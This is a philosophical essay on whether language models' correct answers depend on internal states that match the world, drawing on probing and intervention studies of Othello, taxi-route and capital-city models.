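In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) accepts that models take part in communication but places all the standards on the human side. Only the person who receives an answer can enforce its correctness, only people are accountable for it, and its standing depends on what people do with it. Fenoglio thinks this follows from what it takes to be a participant in a language, so a more capable model wouldn't change it. On this view, a model that invents a fact has produced a fluent statement it wasn't entitled to make, rather than failed at reasoning.

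The move to Kraków shows that users' acceptance can't be what makes an answer correct. For a while after the move, no user objects to "Warsaw", because none of them has heard the news. But the answer is already wrong, and a diplomat who trusted it might travel to Warsaw to visit the foreign ministry and find that it had moved.

Fenoglio can avoid this result because his account, which draws on Wittgenstein, ties correctness to public criteria that hold over time, not to what people happen to think at a given moment. One such criterion for being a capital is designation by the country's law. People determine what the word "capital" means, and the Polish government then determines which city it applies to. Similarly, people had to decide what the symbols on Ophelia's map stood for, but trusting the map couldn't make it correct if it was wrong.

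On this reading, Fenoglio's view is compatible with treating truth as the standard for a model's answers. But he would deny that the model is bound by that standard in the way a person is when they make a claim and can be asked to defend it. This difference matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame for a false answer, but much less for explaining why the answer was false.

### A sum that can't go out of date

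Suppose we ask the model to add 36 and 59 and it answers "95". Again we can ask why it produced that token and why the answer is correct. But as long as the words and numerals keep their meanings, nothing that happens in Poland or anywhere else could make this answer wrong.

The answer could become wrong only if the numerals came to mean something else. People who counted in twelves would use "36" to mean three twelves and six, which is our 42, and "59" to mean our 69. The total is our 111, or nine twelves and three, so they would write it as "93". If they asked a model that had learned to add from our text for 36 + 59, it would still wrongly answer "95".

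Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a more extreme case of this kind against the view that a model's outputs get their meaning from its training text. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different word meanings. If the training text were in English* but otherwise the same, the model would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs. They conclude that the outputs don't depend on what the words mean.

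A defender of broad content can accept that the two models would be identical, like Oscar1 and Oscar2. The example also relies heavily on the text staying the same. People who counted in twelves would write "36 + 59 = 93", and a model trained on their text would learn to write it too. The text would stay the same only if the new meanings were chosen so that people still wanted to write exactly the same sentences. Most other changes in meaning would reach a newly trained model through the text, just as news of a change of capital would.

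Fenoglio, following Wittgenstein and Kripke, says that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can correct you. The example of the people who count in twelves supports part of this view. Nothing inside the model determines whether "36" means thirty-six or forty-two, so the practice of the people who use the numerals has to determine it. But once their practice has settled what the numerals mean, "85" is the wrong answer to our sum even if they all forget to carry the one.

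An individualist can explain much of the model's success at addition. Suppose it adds 6 and 9, writes the 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. This procedure gives the right numeral for any sum, wherever the model is, provided that people there count in tens. The only outside fact we need is what the numerals mean, so we could confirm that "95" was right by checking each step of the addition. No procedure inside the model could do the same for capitals, because we could check every step that led to "Warsaw" without finding out that the government had moved.

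## Altering a model's internal states and scoring its answers

A language model's training history explains why it is usually right about capitals, but not what the model contains as a result. It may contain something like a map of countries and their capitals, and its answers may be correct because that map is accurate. Or it may contain only a record of which words tend to occur together. Researchers have tried to find out which by reading models' internal states and by changing them.

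### Reading a feature off the network

When a model processes the name of a city, each layer produces a list of numbers, h₁, h₂ and so on. A probe is a separate and much simpler program that a researcher trains to work out some feature of the city from these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a weighted sum:

latitude ≈ w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

The researcher finds the weights that work best for cities whose latitudes she knows, then tests the probe on other cities.

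Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes on the internal states of Meta's Llama-2 models. The probes could recover the locations of places around the world, when historical figures lived, and when artworks appeared. There was thus a structural correspondence between the relations among the models' states and the relations among places and times.

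A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can carry relevant information in an easily readable form and still have no effect on behaviour. Williams borrows an example from Shea, in which a person's neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone might find a mapping from these colours to things around the person, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour, so the mapping can't explain the person's behaviour.

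Even if the model uses the state, the state's match with the world may be a by-product. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) trained a much simpler program on 783 million words of text, giving each word a list of 300 numbers. When they subtracted the numbers for "France" from those for "Paris" and added those for "Italy", they got roughly the numbers for "Rome". So a pattern that matches real countries and capitals can come from the way words occur together. The program matches the text, which in turn matches the world, and only the match with the text may help a model succeed.

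### Changing the state

To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers change it and watch what happens, which they call an intervention. A common method uses the probe itself. If L is the error in the probe's reading, compared with a reading the researcher has chosen, she repeatedly replaces the list of numbers h with

h − α × ∂L/∂h,

where α sets the size of each step. This moves the numbers in the direction that brings the reading closer to the chosen one. She then lets the rest of the model run as usual.

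Williams asks two questions about the result: whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure, and whether the model's success depends on how closely that structure matches the world. We can answer only the first from a changed output. If we altered a state and the model's answer changed from "Warsaw" to "Kraków", we would know that the state affects the answer, but not that the model had been right because the state matched Poland.

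The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a test that addresses the question about success more directly. According to Williams, the test is to choose a measure of good performance, intervene on the state, and see whether this "degrades performance". Harding is willing to stipulate the task, but Williams wants the training to determine it. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, also tie structural representation to success, and add that the structures need to match only as closely as the task requires. For example, a map can guide a walker over a mountain without showing any trees.

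A loss of performance alone is weak evidence about what the states represent, though. Pouring coffee into the robot that returns to its charger would make it miss the charger, whatever its states represented. We learn more if performance worsens in the particular way the mismatch predicts, or if a closer match improves it.

### A vector that turns countries into capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the step that takes a model from a country to its capital. They mainly studied GPT-2 Medium, already an old and small model. After each layer, they worked out which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland, this word was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" at layer 19. The change came from a vector, or list of numbers, that layer 19 added to the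 running total.

They then tested this vector on an unrelated prompt, which repeated the words "table mug free China". The obvious next word was "China", and nothing in the prompt suggested capitals. But when the vector replaced the output of one part of each of six later layers, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

Across 248 countries and territories, the method raised the right capital from about tenth place to about third on average, and the right capital came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and it sometimes promoted the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that its training text rarely mentioned. They got weaker results for capitals in a larger model, GPT-J. However, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of another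 country-to-capital vector working in GPT-J in the middle of ordinary prose. After a sentence about a visit to Belarus, for instance, the model mentioned Minsk.

These results are good evidence of sensitivity, since later layers respond to the vector in a similar way for many countries. They are much weaker evidence about success. "Beijing" isn't a correct answer to "table mug free", and if the model's task was to predict the text, the vector made the model worse at it. The vector also fits both explanations of the model's correct answers, because Beijing is the capital of China and people often write the two names together.

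The same study shows that a model can reach a correct answer in different ways. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, "Warsaw" appeared without "Poland" coming first. Removing the parts of the later layers that supply such vectors also did much less harm when the prompt contained the answer. So if Poland moved its capital to Kraków and a user pasted in the news, the model might well answer "Kraków" by copying it, even though its stored association was out of date. The match between the prompt and the facts about Poland would explain that success.

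### Moving Tokyo towards Argentina

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, came closer to testing success because they scored a model's answers as right or wrong. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two small models. In one, GPT-Neo, they then changed the internal state for a city's name halfway through the network and asked the model to complete a sentence about which country the city was in.

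Moving the state so that the probe's reading went further from the city's true location reduced accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to almost zero. Moving the reading closer to the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 of a percentage point, or about two cities in a thousand, though this rise was too consistent to be chance.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing nearly as well as it could. That may be right, but their figures imply that it got only about half the answers right to begin with. If wrong coordinates had caused many of the mistakes, correcting the coordinates should have helped much more. The model may have got most of these cities wrong for other reasons, or the probe may have been reading something that the model hardly used.

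The large fall is also hard to interpret. Moving a state towards a target has an endpoint, but moving it away can continue indefinitely and may produce a state unlike any the later layers processed in training, which would make almost any answer worse. Chen and colleagues found that random changes made no difference in a separate test, in which a classifier they had trained identified the country from the model's last layer, but they don't report the same control for the model's own answers.

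In that separate test, they also tried to move Tokyo to Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. This is better evidence than a general loss of accuracy would be, because the errors matched the false location. However, the shift was too small to change the classifier's final answer.

Williams has two further reservations. The first is that GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text, so its success should depend on how probable its answers were, not on whether they were true. The second is that Chen and colleagues changed only how well the model's internal states matched real locations. They didn't change how well those states matched patterns of words, which might have mattered more.

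### A board that the model never saw

Researchers can separate the world from the words more easily when they control both. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on transcripts of Othello, a game for two players on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares where players had put discs, such as A4. The model learned to continue them without access to the rules or a board.

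After training on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The colours are hard to work out from a list of moves, because a disc can change colour many times. A linear probe misclassified more than 20% of squares, but a slightly more complex probe misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. To check that this accuracy didn't come from the probe alone, they also tried it on an untrained network, where it misclassified at least 25%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence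 Models*, later found a closely related linear representation in the same model, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues changed the model's state so that the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. This changed which moves would be legal. They counted as errors both the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal ones it left out. Judged by the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the intervention and 0.12 after it.

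They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Since no transcript leads to these boards, the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them. A match between the model's states and the squares of a board can therefore explain the result, but a simple list of word patterns can't.

The experiment also indirectly answers Williams's question about success. After the intervention, the model's predictions fitted the altered board almost perfectly, so many of them must have been wrong for the game in the transcript. Before the intervention, its moves were legal because its internal board matched the one the transcript described.

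But the example gives less support to the idea that broad content explains success. The board in a game of Othello follows from the moves, just as a sum follows from its numerals. If two people were playing with real discs and one was flipped by accident, the model's state would still match the board implied by the transcript. Suppose another community labels the squares starting from the opposite corner. The starting position looks the same when the board is rotated 180 degrees, so random games there would give the same transcripts, and training could give the same model. The state that matches one corner of our boards would match the opposite corner of theirs. Its content would be broad because it would depend on the community, but both models would succeed equally often and for the same reason.

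### A taxi model that loses its place

A street map, unlike an Othello board, can become outdated, because the city might close a street. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, generated routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and trained models to predict each turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from the shortest routes on a map with random disturbances, and some from random walks.

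The best model chose a legal turn about 99% of the time, but the map Vafa and colleagues drew from a model's turns looked very little like Manhattan. Forcing the models to take detours also ruined their routes. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models' good performance had hidden an incoherent map.

A high success rate alone doesn't show that a system has an internal map. Someone who follows the same directions to work every day can arrive on time for years without knowing how the streets connect. We only find out whether they know when roadworks send them down a side street.

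Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside such models and reached a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks. They point out that a driver can take the same bad routes either because her map is bad or because she is wrong about where she is on a good map.

The researchers measured how well they could identify each intersection from the models' internal states. They also ran a detour test. Three times out of four, they forced the model to take the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, until it had only just enough moves left to reach its destination.

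| Routes used in training | Intersections that could be read with at least 90% accuracy | Rides with no illegal turn, without detours | Detour rides that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with disturbances | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

For the models in the top two rows, the original conclusion still looks right. The model trained on random walks is different, and Beckmann and colleagues found that it used what they could read. They let the taxi reach an intersection X, next to its destination, and then edited the model's state as if it were at another intersection, T, from which a different turn led to the same destination:

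new state = old state + 1.5 × (pattern for T) − 1.5 × (pattern for X).

After the edit, the model chose the turn that would have been right at T in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it chose it in only 8% of trials when the edit used the patterns of random intersections. The turns in the prompt still led to X, so the model can't have based its choice only on which turns usually follow which.

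They also explain why this model sometimes fails. The model has patterns for 4,516 intersections, and these overlap because it packs them into a small part of its state. When the taxi is on a long ride and still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the pattern for the current intersection gets weaker and interference from the others gets stronger. The model may then take a turn that would be legal at another intersection but not at the current one. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of failure.

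Most important for the question of success, Beckmann and colleagues also tried to make the match closer. After each turn, they added a little more of the pattern for the taxi's true intersection. Rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and successful detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The closer match clearly improved performance, whereas Chen and colleagues had been able to damage their model's answers but barely improve them.

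Different matches also explained different kinds of success. The model has another state that tracks the direction of the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but was very bad at reaching distant destinations. So the model's having a good map explains why the taxi keeps to the streets, but not why it reaches its destination.

As with the reaches for the cup, a factorised explanation can account for a single turn but not for the model's record over thousands of rides, because that record depends on how its states match the intersections. To explain a wrong turn, we need to know which intersection the model's state matched instead of the actual one. Egan could describe this match without calling it representation, but the explanation wouldn't be purely internal, since some routes would stop working if the city closed a street.

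Beckmann and colleagues think the model meets the two conditions that Shea and Williams set for structural representation, since its states match the streets and it exploits the match. It does less well by Lee and Calder's standards, which also require the ability to detect and correct a mismatch. The model can recover its place from its earlier positions on the ride, but it cannot detect that a street has closed.

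### Orbits, and what a model carries over to a new task

A model might match the world closely enough for one task but not for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by the force of gravity. A model could predict where a planet will be next by matching the orbits, without having any state that matches the force.

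Vafa and colleagues gave a model trained on orbits a small amount of information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. If its states were organised around Newton's mechanics, its predictions should have tended towards Newton's forces. Vafa and colleagues report that the models they studied often lacked such a tendency towards the known laws of their domain. Models that did better on this kind of test also did better at learning new tasks that depended on the same laws.

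In Othello, models were found to lean towards the set of legal next moves. Two boards can have different discs and still allow the same moves, so a model could predict legal moves by grouping such boards together. These groups would match what can come next in the transcript rather than the board as a whole.

The taxi model suggests that we don't have to choose between these. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns, but the researchers could still use the patterns to tell almost all the intersections apart. The grouping also made mistakes less harmful, because confusing two intersections did no immediate harm if both allowed the same turns.

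### Canberra or Sydney

A model may name capitals correctly because its states match the real capitals or because they match the way people use the words. For most countries we can't tell which. "Poland" probably occurs with "Warsaw" more often than with any other city, so a state that matches one pattern also matches the other. Williams proposes using countries where the patterns differ. The capital of Australia is Canberra, but "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney". Similarly, the capital of Nigeria is Abuja, but "Nigeria" probably occurs more often with "Lagos".

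Suppose that a model gets from countries to capitals by adding a vector v, as GPT-2 Medium sometimes seems to. At some layer in the middle of the network, we could adjust the states in either of two ways:

- Towards the real capitals, so that Australia + v is closer to Canberra.
- Towards the common word pairs, so that Australia + v is closer to Sydney.

We then compare how the adjustments affect the model's performance. If the model relies on a match with the real capitals, tightening that match should help more than tightening the match with word pairs, and loosening it should do more harm. If the model relies on the match with word pairs, we should see the reverse.

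Moving Australia towards Canberra won't necessarily produce better answers. It obviously would if we made the change just before the output and asked only about capitals. But a state in the middle of the network affects later layers, and training has fitted those layers to the states they normally receive. If they normally receive word pairs, they may already correct for Sydney's fame when a question is about capitals. After we move the state towards Canberra, they could still apply that correction when it isn't needed.

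Suppose first that the model has only learned to predict text, and imagine 100 passages that mention Australia's capital. In 80 of them a careful writer puts "Canberra", and in 20 a careless one puts "Sydney". The model's score is the average probability it gives to the word the writer actually used. If it gives "Canberra" 70% in the careful passages and "Sydney" 50% in the careless ones, its score is

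0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66.

Invented results like these would support the two hypotheses:

| | No change | Moved towards the real capitals | Moved towards the common word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that favour a match with real capitals | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Scores that favour a match with word pairs | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

As we saw, a model could use the real capital even when it imitates a writer who gets it wrong. The top row might still surprise readers who expect a text predictor to rely only on patterns in text.

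If a model has also been trained to give true answers, we would score its answers for truth instead, which could change the verdict. An adjustment that made the model answer "Canberra" in every passage would make all its answers true, but only 80 out of 100 would be correct predictions.

The earlier studies suggest making the two adjustments equally large and comparing them with random ones. They also suggest choosing countries that the model often gets wrong, so that it has room to improve, and asking about more than the capital, for example where the parliament meets or where ambassadors live. Neither Merullo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues varied the two matches separately, and Williams leaves the experiment to future research.

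If someone did the experiment and found that moving the states towards the real capitals helped more, a sceptic could still say that the model relies on a more specific pattern in the text. After the words "the capital of Australia is", most writers put "Canberra", even if "Australia" occurs more often with "Sydney" elsewhere. This objection is fair, because Williams's pairs separate the real capitals from simple word pairs but not from every pattern in what people write.

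A harder test would use a country whose capital most writers get wrong. They might name the big port, while the same body of text mentions a parliament, a supreme court and embassies in a small inland town. If moving the model's state towards the small town improved its answers about all of these, the sceptic would have to find a pattern of words that picked out the town even though hardly anyone had called it the capital. He could probably find one, but it would be complicated, and the simplest description of what its parts had in common would be that they were all signs of where the capital was.
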